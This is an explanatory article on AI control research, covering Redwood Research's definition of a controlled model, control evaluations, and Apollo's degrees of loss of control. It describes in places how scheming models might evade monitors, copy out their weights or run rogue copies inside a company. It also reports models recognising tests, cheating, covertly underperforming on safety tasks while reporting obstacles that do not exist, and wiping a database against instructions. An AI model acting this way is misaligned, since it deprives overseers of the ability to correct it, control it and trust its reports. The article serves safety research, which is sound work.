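# How AI control research defines control: preventing unrecoverable harm even if a model is scheming

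## What AI control research is about

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how a developer can use a powerful AI model without catastrophe even if the model is secretly working against the developer. Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the field under that name in late 2023 and early 2024. The need for control arises when a company wants to use a model it has trained to write its software and run its experiments, but cannot tell whether training gave the model the aims the company intended or only taught it to act as though it had them.

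### Scheming and trust

A *misaligned* model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, says in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026) that training leaves models pursuing high scores, and that they increasingly cheat and lie to get them. A model misaligned in this way may have no aim beyond the score.

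A *scheming* model is a misaligned model that hides its aims and chooses actions that raise its chance of eventually gaining power. The part about power comes from Redwood's usage, and other groups often leave it out. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for this behaviour, calls an AI scheming if it covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) acknowledges that people have used the word for different phenomena. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) applies it to coding agents that got around guardrails against deleting files, and treats misalignment without covertness as only "scheming-related". When OpenAI and Apollo measured scheming in 2025, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withheld or distorted information relevant to the task. A published "scheming rate"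 therefore usually measures concealment, and may provide little evidence about plans to gain power.

Nobody has measured how likely scheming in the narrow sense is. In a 2024 talk titled *AI Control*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood guessed 20% for AIs that could speed up AI research tenfold, 35% for AIs that could replace top human experts at every task, and 55% for systems built with about a million times more effective compute than that (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). These are one advocate's guesses, but a developer who found them even roughly plausible could not ignore the possibility of scheming or assume it was certain.

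Control researchers sort models by ability. An *untrusted* model is capable enough that its developer cannot rule out scheming. A *trusted* model is one the developer judges too weak to be scheming, though it can still make mistakes. In *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, an April 2024 episode of the podcast AXRP, Shlegeris gave GPT-4 as his example of a trusted model, partly because it answered questions about how it would grab power so poorly. The labels depend on ability rather than loyalty, so even a perfectly loyal model becomes untrusted once it is good enough at planning.

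The point at which to stop trusting a model is unsettled. Asked about it after his talk, Shlegeris said this was the question to which Redwood had "the worst answer". He provisionally proposed to stop trusting models once they could plan against safety measures about as well as a reasonably informed person with three minutes to think. The models that companies most want to use in late 2026 are very likely past that low bar.

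### Why good behaviour in tests cannot settle the matter

Testing a model's behaviour doesn't reliably show whether it is scheming. A scheming model has a strong reason to behave well in tests, because passing them is how it gets deployed, so the developer would see good behaviour in either case.

Passing a test is weak evidence that a model is not scheming. Suppose a developer starts with a 20% chance that its model is scheming. A well-meaning model would pass the test 99% of the time, and a scheming model that understands the stakes would pass 95% of the time. A pass would then lower the chance of scheming only to about 19%. More tests help only if a scheming model is less likely to pass them than a well-meaning one, and the developer does not know whether it is.

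Training has the same problem. In the AXRP interview, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood pointed out that if a developer catches a model misbehaving and trains the behaviour away, the result might be an aligned model or one that has become better at hiding its misalignment.

This argument is theoretical, and it would matter less if models could not tell a test from real use, but they often can. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being in an evaluation has already influenced the results of alignment tests that rely on behaviour. In 2025 work by OpenAI and Apollo, special training cut covert actions in two OpenAI models from around 13% to 0.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. But the researchers also found that recognising a test caused lower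 rates of covert action, so some unknown part of the improvement may be due to the models behaving differently when they recognise a test.

A newer and much rougher result suggests the same thing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's model Fable 5.2 in an environment that offered an easy way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with a line saying that the environment measured agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

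The best counter-evidence is OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared how six models acted in a safety test with how they acted in comparable real use. The test measured whether models respect warnings. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, as reported in Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but the model's guess about the test's purpose did. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they guessed correctly and in 22.8% when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions.

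Tests may sometimes overstate the risk from ordinary models, but the study's evidence for this is thin, because it covers only six models and matches test cases to real ones only approximately. The study gives no reason to expect the same for a scheming model. Such a model would be trying to work out what the tester wanted, and the attempts in which a model worked this out were the ones that scored well.

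Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's case for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. It rated its agreement with the claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals as "Uncertain", and *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that its main concern was test recognition.

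OpenAI ran into the problem outside the test suite in November 2026, when its researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, was abandoning working solutions on safety research tasks and reporting obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description, according to thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. In most of the original sessions, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

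Marcus Williams, quoted in the same post, saw no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He suggested that the model finds such tasks dubious and would rather not refuse openly. That seems more likely than scheming, but it is an inference about the model's motives, and a developer who has to rely on such inferences when deciding whether to deploy a model is in a bad position.

### Two lines of defence

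Greenblatt and Shlegeris proposed in January 2024 to stop resting everything on that bet. In Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, they separate two ways of preventing a scheming model from causing a catastrophe. *Alignment* ensures that the model is not scheming. *Control* ensures that the developer will be safe even if it is, because the model is not capable of getting past the safety measures. A scheming model causes a catastrophe only if both fail. (They use "alignment" in a deliberately narrow sense. Most people would ask more of an aligned model than that it is not scheming.)

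Shlegeris's talk puts the same idea as a product of probabilities:

P(catastrophe and scheming) = P(scheming) × P(catastrophe | scheming)

Alignment work lowers the chance that a model is scheming, and control work lowers the chance of catastrophe if it is. If the chance of scheming is 10% and control cuts the chance of catastrophe given scheming to 10%, the overall risk of catastrophe from scheming is 1%. Multiplying these probabilities is correct by definition, even if the two defences tend to fail together. They might, since Shlegeris guesses that more capable models are both more likely to scheme and harder to control.

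Control concerns what a model is able to do, whereas alignment concerns its inclinations, which a scheming model can fake. Redwood Research's page *AI Control* says the main attraction of control is that a developer can measure a model's capability to subvert the safety measures instead of its propensity to do so.

A good objection is that a model can fake incapacity too. According to Kumari, Anthropic's report warns that models might deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities, and in the Astra episode a model covertly did less than it could, whatever the reason. Redwood's answer is that developers can draw out a model's ability by training it directly on the task and seeing how good it gets, while they have no equivalent method for intentions. This makes ability easier to measure, but the results still can't safely be taken at face value. In the Redwood Research essay,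 Greenblatt and Shlegeris estimate that if an evaluation put the chance of catastrophe from scheming models below 1%, the true figure would probably be 5% to 20%, because the evaluation could go wrong. With a 10% chance of scheming, the overall risk would be 0.5% to 2%.

They argued that control deserved at least as much investment as alignment, and that it was the more tractable way to reduce risk from scheming over the following eight years. Work on alignment continues. Apollo Research wants developers to be able to show that training never rewarded subversion, that strong tests find no propensity for it, that no model attempted it in internal use, and that subversive reasoning would be detected. Detection would help against a scheming model, while the other three claims are evidence that the model isn't scheming. The evidence from tests has all the weaknesses described above.

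AI control is modeled on computer security. A company that takes security seriously does some vetting of its staff, but it also assumes that some employees are compromised and makes sure they cannot do serious damage. Shlegeris gives the example of Google, which considers it unacceptable for an individual employee to be able to read a customer's Gmail, a rule that works even if Google does not know which of its engineers is a spy.

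The comparison with a company makes the developer's problem look easier than it is. A company assumes that a few of its employees are compromised and that the rest will help to catch them. In the AXRP interview, Shlegeris set a stricter standard for AI developers, that they should be safe even if every model capable of scheming is scheming at once, each as well as it can. In that case, the developer has to rely on people and weaker models to catch the schemers.

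### Who does this research

The idea of restraining an AI is old, and Shlegeris says that many of his arguments are not original. Earlier discussions used the term "boxing", which suggests a very powerful system with almost no means of acting. Greenblatt prefers "control" because he has in mind systems closer to human ability, with enough freedom to do a lot of work under observation. People worried about AI takeover had also rejected casual versions of the proposal, usually because these ignored the possibility that models might evade detection or collude. Redwood's contribution was to assume that models would behave this way and ask whether a set of safety measures would still work.

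Greenblatt and colleagues published the founding paper, *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, in December 2023, according to Redwood Research's *Reading List*. Other researchers and AI companies have since built on it. The UK government's AI Security Institute worked with Redwood on a sketch of how a developer might argue that its model could not subvert control measures. The institute also lists control among the research areas of its Alignment Project.

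By late 2026 Redwood Research was advising Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to its own *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*. In August Redwood's chief scientist and two METR staff members published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. In a separate pilot, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The field has moved from experiments in a simple programming setting, with GPT-4 standing in for a deceptive model, to work inside the leading companies, though two people testing for three weeks is still a small amount of outside scrutiny.

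### Control and being in control

"Control" is an awkward name because people ordinarily say they are in control of something when they direct it and can stop it or change its course. Redwood's technical sense concerns what a model would be able to bring about if it tried. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the word differently again. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) writes about controlling an AI's motivations, which Redwood would call alignment, and controlling the options available to it.

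A developer can have control in the technical sense but not the everyday sense, or vice versa. The Redwood Research essay uses "uncontrollable" for a model too capable for control measures to work, and notes that such a model could still be safe because it is aligned. It might do everything its developer asked. Conversely, a developer might have excellent safeguards against a scheming model and still hand over more and more decisions that nobody checks, even if no model ever schemed.

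Policy documents also use the term "loss of control" for AI systems operating outside human control, and UK AISI recommends control research as a practical way to reduce that risk. This recommendation relies on the assumption that control in the technical sense protects what people ordinarily care about. Whether controlling a model in the technical sense means its developer has kept control depends first on exactly what a controlled model must be unable to do.

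## The definition of a controlled model

In their 2024 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Shlegeris define control as a property of safety techniques. A set of techniques has "the control property" if a model that might be scheming could not find and carry out any strategy with more than a small probability of causing an unacceptable outcome. A controlled model is one that works under techniques with this property.

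The definition is easier to examine as a formula. Under safety measures S, a model is controlled at tolerance ε if

max P(unacceptable outcome | S, a) ≤ ε

where a ranges over every strategy the model is able to find and carry out. This is a formalisation of the authors' prose, and they do not write it this way themselves. To apply it, a developer takes the most dangerous strategy the model could manage while the safety measures are running, and checks that even this strategy is very unlikely to lead to the outcome the developer wants to rule out.

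### The parts of the formula

The "model" here means every running copy of the model, together with any other untrusted models that might help it. Ideally the developer would assign a probability to each possible set of schemers, such as the newest model alone or the newest model and its predecessor. Greenblatt and Shlegeris know of no principled way to choose those probabilities, so they treat every untrusted model as a schemer.

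The measures S are the developer's whole plan for training, testing and using the model. Control researchers call this plan a *protocol*. It includes automated monitoring, human review, limits on what the model can access, and ordinary computer security.

A strategy is a plan with some chance of success. In Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control*, Shlegeris illustrates why this matters with the field's founding experiment, in which a model wrote code containing hidden flaws. Some of the flawed code got past every safety measure. The researchers used the attacks' success rate as their estimate of the risk, rather than concluding that the measures were worthless because a successful attack existed.

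In a *control evaluation*, researchers assume that the model is excellent at planning and measure how well it carries out a plan. A red team (people who play the adversary) searches for dangerous strategies and then trains the model to carry them out. The red team has plenty of time and knows the safety measures, but it does not see the specific tasks used in the test, so the model has to adapt the strategies to them.

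The developer decides which unacceptable outcome the measures must prevent. Greenblatt and Shlegeris give the examples of a model copying its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) out of the company, or hacking the company's datacentre. They also count it as a success if the developer catches the model before it causes a catastrophe.

The definition describes the tolerated probability only as "small", and a footnote adds that the exact probability matters more in practice than whether it falls below a threshold. If the tolerance is 1%, a protocol with a risk of 0.9% passes and one with a risk of 1.1% fails, although the two are almost equally safe. A tolerance also needs a time period, because a risk of 1% a year adds up to nearly 5% over five years if it stays the same and the years are independent.

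The definition does not require the model to be useful, so a developer could satisfy it by switching the model off. The same footnote addresses this with a broader measure, the expected value of the results when a model is competently trying to cause bad ones. This measure counts useful work as well as avoiding disaster, but it is much harder to estimate.

### Control belongs to a model together with its measures

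Suppose a company tolerates up to a 1% chance that a model's most dangerous strategy succeeds. With a monitoring system running, the chance is 0.5%, so the model is controlled. If the monitor fails and the chance rises to 40%, the model is no longer controlled, although the model itself has not changed. If the company repairs the monitor but switches to a more capable model whose most dangerous strategy has a 15% chance of success, the new model is not controlled either, although the measures are the same as before.

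It makes no sense to call a model controlled without naming the measures around it. Redwood's current page, *AI Control*, calls an AI controlled if it cannot cause damage even when it is badly misaligned, and leaves the measures implicit. A reader could easily take this as a fact about the AI alone and conclude that it would still be controlled if someone ran it elsewhere.

*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could make a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. The paper uses "harm inability" for a model that could not cause an unacceptable outcome even without safety measures, and "harm control" for a model that could cause one without those measures but not with them. Ordinary tests for dangerous capabilities check for harm inability.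 Control matters once a model fails those tests and the company still wants to use it.

A developer also has to keep the measures working. Balesni and colleagues point out that human reviewers become less vigilant after long periods without incidents, that the systems around a model change, and that a thief who stole the weights could run the model without the measures. A developer may therefore learn little about the risk in September from an evaluation done in March, even if the model is the same.

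Some of the measures are themselves AI models. *Safety Cases* (2024) gives the example of a "watchdog" model that checks an agent's work. The developer assumes that the agent is doing its best to cause a disaster and that the watchdog is reliable, but has to justify the watchdog's reliability separately. Control of one model can therefore depend on trust in another. Redwood's solution is to use a watchdog too weak to scheme, which makes it important to decide when a model stops being trusted.

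### Ability rather than inclination

A hostile model counts as controlled if its best attack would fail, because the formula does not include how likely a model is to choose a harmful strategy.

The researchers who proposed this definition based it on a model's ability rather than its aims because they think developers can measure ability better. In his talk *AI Control*, Shlegeris said that predicting a model's aims means predicting how its training will generalise to new situations, which the field of machine learning is very bad at.

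Greenblatt and Shlegeris would not let a developer count any technique in a control evaluation if it depends on how a scheming model thinks. Their example is a detector trained to recognise dangerous actions from a model's internal activity. It might work well, but that depends on how a schemer represents danger internally, and a schemer might distort any experiment meant to find out. Human code review, by contrast, depends only on whether the model can write a flaw that the reviewers miss, which a developer can test.

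The relevant ability is how well the model would do if it were really trying, which is less than engineers might get out of it with years of work. When testing for this ability, the developer will underestimate the danger if the model hides what it can do, and overestimate it if the training used in the test teaches the model something new. Shlegeris suggests reducing overestimation by testing on a wide range of tasks that differ from the training examples.

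Other researchers are less confident that this kind of measurement is ready to use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) judged that developers could not yet support control arguments with well-established methods. A control evaluation gives strong evidence only if the red team is better than the model at getting past the control measures, and Balesni and colleagues knew of no reliable way to show this. They thought a red team was plausibly better than the models of 2024, because it can learn from failed attempts, while a model that fails will probably be caught. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) adds that this claim becomes hard to justify once a model is comparable to human experts.

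Arguments about a model's ability can also fail. Google DeepMind made a safety case that its model was incapable of scheming, but outside reviewers concluded in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the case lacked the rigour needed for such an important deployment. That case was about the ability to scheme, which is different from the ability to defeat safety measures.

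Researchers have got better at studying models' inclinations. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) measured how 12 features of a model's surroundings affected unsanctioned behaviour by 23 models in 11 test environments. Such measurements can help a developer learn what makes misbehaviour more common. But the definition of control needs an upper limit on what a model would do if it were concealing its aims, and these measurements can't provide one. Redwood's preference for measuring ability still seems right for that purpose.

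### How bad the outcome has to be

The same group of researchers has described the outcome control should prevent in different ways. In 2024, Greenblatt and Shlegeris wanted to prevent "unacceptably bad outcomes". In 2025, Greenblatt described control in Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* as preventing AIs from being able to cause "existential problems". On its current page, Redwood requires that an AI be unable "to cause damage". UK AISI uses a fourth wording, "catastrophic harm".

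Suppose a model maintains the computer systems of a group of hospitals. Under the current safety measures, the worst thing it could do is erase the patient records and their backups, and it would succeed half the time if it tried. If it succeeded, the hospitals would cancel operations for a week and rebuild the records from paper, and some patients would suffer from the delay.

This model is not controlled under the wording on Redwood's current page, because it can obviously cause damage. It is controlled under Greenblatt's 2025 wording, because losing one hospital group's records does not threaten humanity. It would probably also be controlled under UK AISI's wording, depending on where "catastrophic" begins. Under the 2024 wording, the answer depends on whether the developer considers losing the records unacceptable.

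"Damage" is probably just a loose word on a web page meant for newcomers. Read literally, it would mean that almost no AI agent with enough access to be useful counts as controlled. The differences between the other wordings have practical consequences. Greenblatt ranks seven threats that control should prevent, and puts unmonitored copies of a model running inside the AI company first. Terrorism and the hacking of outside organisations, where they do not involve such copies, come last, partly because he thinks they may be very easy to prevent. The managers of an organisation that could be hacked, such as a hospital, would rank the threats differently.

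"Unacceptable" is the most useful of these words because the developer has to write down what it means. Balesni and colleagues include some early steps toward catastrophe in their list of examples, such as a model gaining the ability to run code without monitoring. A developer who rules out such a step sets a much stricter standard than one who rules out only the catastrophe it might lead to, even if both have the same risk tolerance.

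A developer's written list of harmful outcomes can still be incomplete. DeepMind built its safety case around severe harm, which it associated with the sabotage of code, research and decisions. Its outside reviewers identified several other outcomes, including worldwide disruption of Google's services and cyberattacks on critical national infrastructure. A model could pass every test for the listed outcomes and still be able to cause one that nobody thought of. These wordings also don't directly cover whether people could recover from an outcome.

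### From a test result to a risk

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model is scheming, which is Shlegeris's guess for AIs that could speed up AI research tenfold. A control evaluation then finds a 1% chance of catastrophe if the model is scheming. The overall risk of catastrophe from scheming is

20% × 1% = 0.2%

This takes the evaluation at face value. Greenblatt and Shlegeris would correct the 1% to somewhere between 5% and 20%, in case the red team missed a better strategy or the model hid some of its ability. The overall risk is then

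20% × 5% = 1% to 20% × 20% = 4%

The correction makes the risk five to twenty times as high. The authors estimated this correction by judgement in early 2024 and did not derive it from data.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model is 1% if the developer's evaluation is sound and 50% if it is faulty. A corrected estimate of 5%, which allows for both cases, then implies about an 8% chance that the evaluation is faulty, and a corrected estimate of 20% implies about a 39% chance. If the developer improved its safety measures enough to lower the 1% to 0.1%, the corrected estimate would fall only from 5% to 4.2%, or from 20% to 19.4%. Almost all of the remaining risk would come from the possibility that the evaluation was faulty, so the developer should put its effort into checking the evaluation.

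The 20% figure is no more reliable. Balesni and colleagues split it into the chance that a model is capable of scheming and the chance that it will scheme if it is capable. A 50% chance of the first and a 40% chance of the second would give 20%. They find the split useful for organising an argument, but warn that current methods of estimating these probabilities would very likely give badly calibrated results. The calculation is more useful for seeing which assumption matters most than for deciding that a 0.2% risk is acceptable.

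### Is "even if" too pessimistic?

Control researchers usually make assumptions that go well beyond scheming. In his essay on conservative assumptions, Shlegeris lists the ones he typically makes. He assumes that the model tries to subvert the safety measures all the time, and that it plans extremely well without leaving any visible trace. He also assumes that all its copies follow one coordinated strategy, that it knows exactly which measures are in use and a lot about the tasks it will receive, and that it can misbehave at a precisely chosen rate, such as once in ten thousand cases.

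A natural objection is that no real model is like this, and that preparing for one wastes money. Shlegeris accepts much of this objection. He doesn't think most of the risk from misaligned AI comes from situations where all the assumptions hold, and he finds it plausible that the earliest catastrophic risk will come from less competent and coherent models. For one study, his colleagues needed specialised hardware to work out the adversary's best strategy, and he calls it "basically absurd" to think an AI could do this in its head.

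The precautions would also be expensive. In 2024 Greenblatt and Shlegeris guessed that maintaining control would take about 10% of a company's resources by the time AI had doubled the speed of the company's work. Shlegeris now reports that all the AI companies consider his level of caution too costly. He thinks that if AI surpasses human abilities within five years of his essay, it is more likely than not that no leading company will have clear evidence that its plans keep catastrophic risk below 1% a year.

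He replies that each assumption is plausible by itself, and that measures good enough for the imagined adversary would also be good enough for a weaker one. The assumptions also simplify testing, because it is fairly straightforward to test whether a model can carry out a particular plan, but very hard to test how well its copies could coordinate or how much it has worked out about its surroundings. If companies could argue that their models lacked these abilities, they would have many more opportunities to mislead a regulator or themselves. He compares this approach to the cryptographic principle that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

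The reply is a convincing defence of the test, but less convincing as advice on how to spend a limited budget. A measure that would stop nearly every realistic schemer counts for nothing in the test if the imagined schemer could defeat it. Shlegeris gives the example of using one copy of a model to monitor another, which is cheap and probably works well unless the copies collude. A conservative evaluation undervalues this measure. A company that can afford only a few precautions might therefore choose worse ones if it followed the results strictly. Shlegeris is now less enthusiastic about the conservative assumptions than he was, and thinks about half of control research should make them.

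He also regrets using the word "control" both for lowering the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model and for evaluations that make all these assumptions. The two differ in which strategies the formula covers. The definition requires only that the developer be safe from strategies the model can actually find and carry out. A conservative evaluation is more pessimistic because it adds strategies that only a better planner would find. A model that passes a sound evaluation of this kind is controlled, but a model that fails might be controlled too.

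### Models that misbehave without scheming

Most of the bad behaviour that companies see today does not come from scheming, according to *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account of a conference that Redwood held in April with the research organisation FAR.AI. Järviniemi and colleagues found that strategic and non-strategic features of a model's environment contributed about equally to unsanctioned behaviour. A definition of control that covered only consistent schemers would therefore miss much of the behaviour that developers need to guard against.

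The control definition covers more than scheming models. If a model's most dangerous strategy has at most a 1% chance of causing unrecoverable harm, then so does every other strategy it can follow, and any mixture of them. This limit applies however often the model misbehaves and whatever its reason. It covers a model that attacks constantly, one that misbehaves on one day in a hundred, and one that cheats because it wants a high score. Replacing "even if the model is scheming" with "whatever the model does" would therefore not change the definition.

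In 2024 Greenblatt and Shlegeris mentioned that control could help with kinds of misalignment other than scheming, but they expected developers to find easier ways to handle those other kinds. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research has since written about the subject in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*. A *fitness-seeking* model mainly wants to do well in training and evaluations, for example by getting a high reward for its current task. Mallen agrees that measures that would work against the worst case also work against these milder motives.

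Control measures do not solve every problem a misaligned model causes. Mallen's main near-term worry is sloppy work. A model that cares only about what its developer can check may produce safety research that looks excellent but is wrong. Monitoring can block a harmful action, but it cannot make the model do good research.

The words "able to find" also leave out strategies that a model is given. Somebody who tampered with a model's training data could make it cause harm in response to a signal, even if the model was far too weak to invent the plan itself. Balesni and colleagues do not count this as scheming, but think a complete safety case should address it. Mallen raises the similar possibility that an outsider might win the help of fitness-seeking models by promising them a reward, since these models are often easy to satisfy. To cover these cases, the definition also has to include strategies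 that other people or AIs could give the model.

Mallen also proposes evaluations with weaker assumptions, because he is concerned that a fitness-seeking model might develop more ambitious aims while in use, starting in one copy and spreading to others. The red team would control only a small, perhaps random, share of the model's actions and try to cause a safety failure somewhere else. The model would behave normally the rest of the time.

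This is closer to how current models behave, and it would give credit for measures that take few resources and are undervalued in the standard test. But somebody has to decide how large the red team's share should be, which means judging how often the model is inclined to misbehave. Redwood based its definition on what a model is able to do so that it wouldn't have to rely on such judgements. If the share is too small, a model could pass the new evaluation and still be able to cause the outcome the developer wanted to rule out.

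## Which outcomes count as losing control

Control researchers most want to prevent unrecoverable harm, meaning harm that people could not later stop or reverse. Unrecoverability is hard to use as a test, because whether people can recover from an event usually depends on what happens after it.

Suppose a model copies its weights to a rented server on a Monday. The company might find the server on Tuesday and shut it down with no lasting harm. But if the copy has spread to forty other machines by then, the company may never find them all. The company has to decide how seriously to respond on Monday, when it can't tell the two cases apart.

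Researchers testing safety measures can't run an experiment until civilisation fails to recover, so they have to stop at some earlier event and count that as the failure.

### Events that stand in for unrecoverable harm

Control researchers mainly count two events as losing control. In one, a model's weights leave the company, either because a person steals them or because the model copies them out itself (*self-exfiltration*). The other is a *rogue deployment* inside the company. A rogue deployment is a running copy of a model to which the developer's safety measures do not apply. Stolen weights can also lead to a rogue deployment, but on somebody else's computers.

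Both events are concrete enough to test for, and both usually come before most of the damage. After either one, a developer's evidence about risk no longer holds, because control evaluation results don't apply to a copy of the model running without the control measures.

In his Redwood Research essay on threats, Greenblatt treats rogue deployments as the extreme case of breaking security rules that must always hold inside an AI company, such as the rule that the company monitors every agent it uses internally. A model can also break these rules in smaller ways, for example by gaining permissions it should not have or by running with some of the safety measures weakened. If a developer used any such breach as its stand-in for unrecoverable harm, it would get earlier warnings, but more of them would be false alarms.

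A stand-in can mislead in both directions, which is easier to see if the risk is split in two:

P(unrecoverable harm) = P(stand-in) × P(unrecoverable harm | stand-in) + P(unrecoverable harm without the stand-in)

Suppose a developer keeps the chance of a rogue deployment down to 1%, and one rogue deployment in ten would end in unrecoverable harm. The first term, the chance of a rogue deployment that ends in unrecoverable harm, is then 0.1%. In the other nine cases out of ten, the developer would be treating a recoverable event as a disaster, which is reasonable because it provides a warning in time to prevent unrecoverable harm.

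The second term is more worrying. Suppose there is a 0.3% chance that a model does unrecoverable harm while the safety measures still apply to every copy of it, perhaps by sabotaging the research meant to make its successors safe. The total risk is then 0.4%, and three quarters of it would not involve a rogue deployment. These numbers are invented to illustrate a real problem. Greenblatt does not treat the stand-ins as complete. He ranks getting useful, unsabotaged work out of a model as his second priority, just below preventing rogue deployments inside the company and above preventing self-exfiltration.

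### Why a copy inside the company can be worse than an escape

Greenblatt thinks a rogue copy of a model that stays inside the company's datacentre could be substantially worse than one that escapes onto the internet, which is the scenario people who worry about AI often imagine.

One reason is that an escaped model would probably have much less computing power than the AI companies, so other developers with similar models would outpace it. A rogue copy inside the company is already close to some of the largest concentrations of computing power in the world.

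The other reason is that a rogue copy inside the company has more access than an escaped model, which has to attack from outside like any other hacker. The internal copy might be able to interfere with the company's experiments and with the training of its next models. It could make alignment research fail, or ensure that a safety technique the company thought it was applying had no effect.

Greenblatt gives the example of a model that secretly uses a large fraction, such as 25%, of an AI company's computing power and can tamper with whatever else is running in the datacentre. He says such a model would have "de facto control over the core operations of the AI company". It could use the computing power to do its own AI research, develop weapons or make better plans for gaining power, while the company's staff still believed they were in charge.

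Greenblatt argues that a company could fail to notice a quarter of its most expensive resource going missing, most plausibly once AIs already do most of its research and development by themselves. People would then have much less idea what each job in the datacentre was for, and the AIs might work too quickly and with too much coordination for human checks to keep up. He still calls the viability of rogue internal deployments "quite unclear" and would like security experts to study it.

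The comparison is also between worst cases. A rogue internal copy with little computing power and no special permissions would be much less dangerous than the one in the illustration, and might well be less dangerous than an escape. If the company finds an internal copy early enough, it can switch off the machines, which it can't do to a copy that has escaped to forty servers in several countries. So the internal case is probably easier to recover from than an escape if the company detects it quickly, and harder if it doesn't. Greenblatt's ranking makes most sense as an argument for spending heavily on detection inside the company.

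His ranking assumes a developer willing to make a serious effort, something like a six-month pause to deal with misalignment risk. If the developer were willing to do less, he would put getting useful work out of the models first, because preventing internal rogue deployments might not be feasible. If a pause of more than five years looked likely, he might move preventing self-exfiltration up to second place, above useful work, because an escaped model could make a long pause unworkable. In both cases, he still doesn't rank preventing an escape above preventing a rogue deployment inside the company.

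Other circumstances change how bad an escape would be. If the weights are already public, or many groups have already stolen them, one more copy adds less danger. An escape could still be lethal if attacking is much easier than defending, or if the model allied itself with a government that had plenty of computing power but couldn't steal the model.

### Apollo's three degrees

These stand-ins help a developer decide when to act. A government that hears about an incident also needs to know how bad it is, but officials use "loss of control" for anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to the end of humanity.

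In a report for Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) proposed two axes for judging which outcomes count as losing control. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which means stopping both the AI's further actions and the harmful process it has already started.

They then distinguish three degrees:

- **Deviation** causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain. Their examples include a coding agent that wiped a production database after its user had told it not to change anything, and an OpenAI agent that bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option.
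- **Bounded loss of control** causes great damage and is difficult to contain, but people can contain it, possibly at great cost. In one scenario from the literature, an AI locks administrators out of critical infrastructure. People eventually pull the systems offline, and recovery is slow.
- **Strict loss of control** is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues do not count deviation as loss of control at all. They think the term should begin with the bounded kind.

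To find the boundaries, they reviewed 130 works for scenarios that met at least one of four existing definitions of loss of control. They found 40 and kept the 12 whose outcomes were described in enough detail to estimate an economic cost. For half of these they used an existing estimate for the same kind of disaster, and for the other half they made their own rough calculation.

They placed each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100 using

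score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(550 trillion)

so that a cost of $1 scores 0, a cost of $550 trillion scores 100, and every tenfold increase in cost adds about 6.8 points. The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at about $1.4 billion, which scores 62. It comes from a 2011 exercise in which the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies decided how large various disasters had to be to count as national events. For a cyberattack on data the threshold was $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted it for inflation. The upper line is existential catastrophe. Eight of the scenarios fall between the two lines, including pandemics, a war and attacks on infrastructure, and four are at the top, all of them human extinction.

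Stix and colleagues plot 12 scenarios by severity and persistence. They found persistence too hard to estimate separately, so they used the same cost figure for both axes, which puts every point on a diagonal line. They say persistence and severity are close enough for these scenarios. But the graph cannot show whether there are severe events that are easy to stop or mild ones that nobody can stop, which are the cases where a second axis would be useful.

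Their idea of persistence also doesn't cover repairing the damage. They compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes partway through, without standing the fallen ones up again. Suppose a model deletes the only copy of a national archive in ten minutes and an engineer then switches the model off. The event has very low persistence because it is over, but the archive is permanently lost. Control researchers' idea of unrecoverable harm has to include cases like this one if the loss is serious enough.

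The lower boundary has less support than the upper one. The least costly of the 12 scenarios costs $30 billion, about twenty times the $1.4 billion line, so the scenarios would fit equally well with a line at $10 billion or at $100 million. The American agencies used the $100 million line for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. Stix and colleagues take the absence of less costly scenarios as a sign that "loss of control" does not refer to the small failures that happen today, but it may only reflect a preference for large disasters among people who write AI scenarios.

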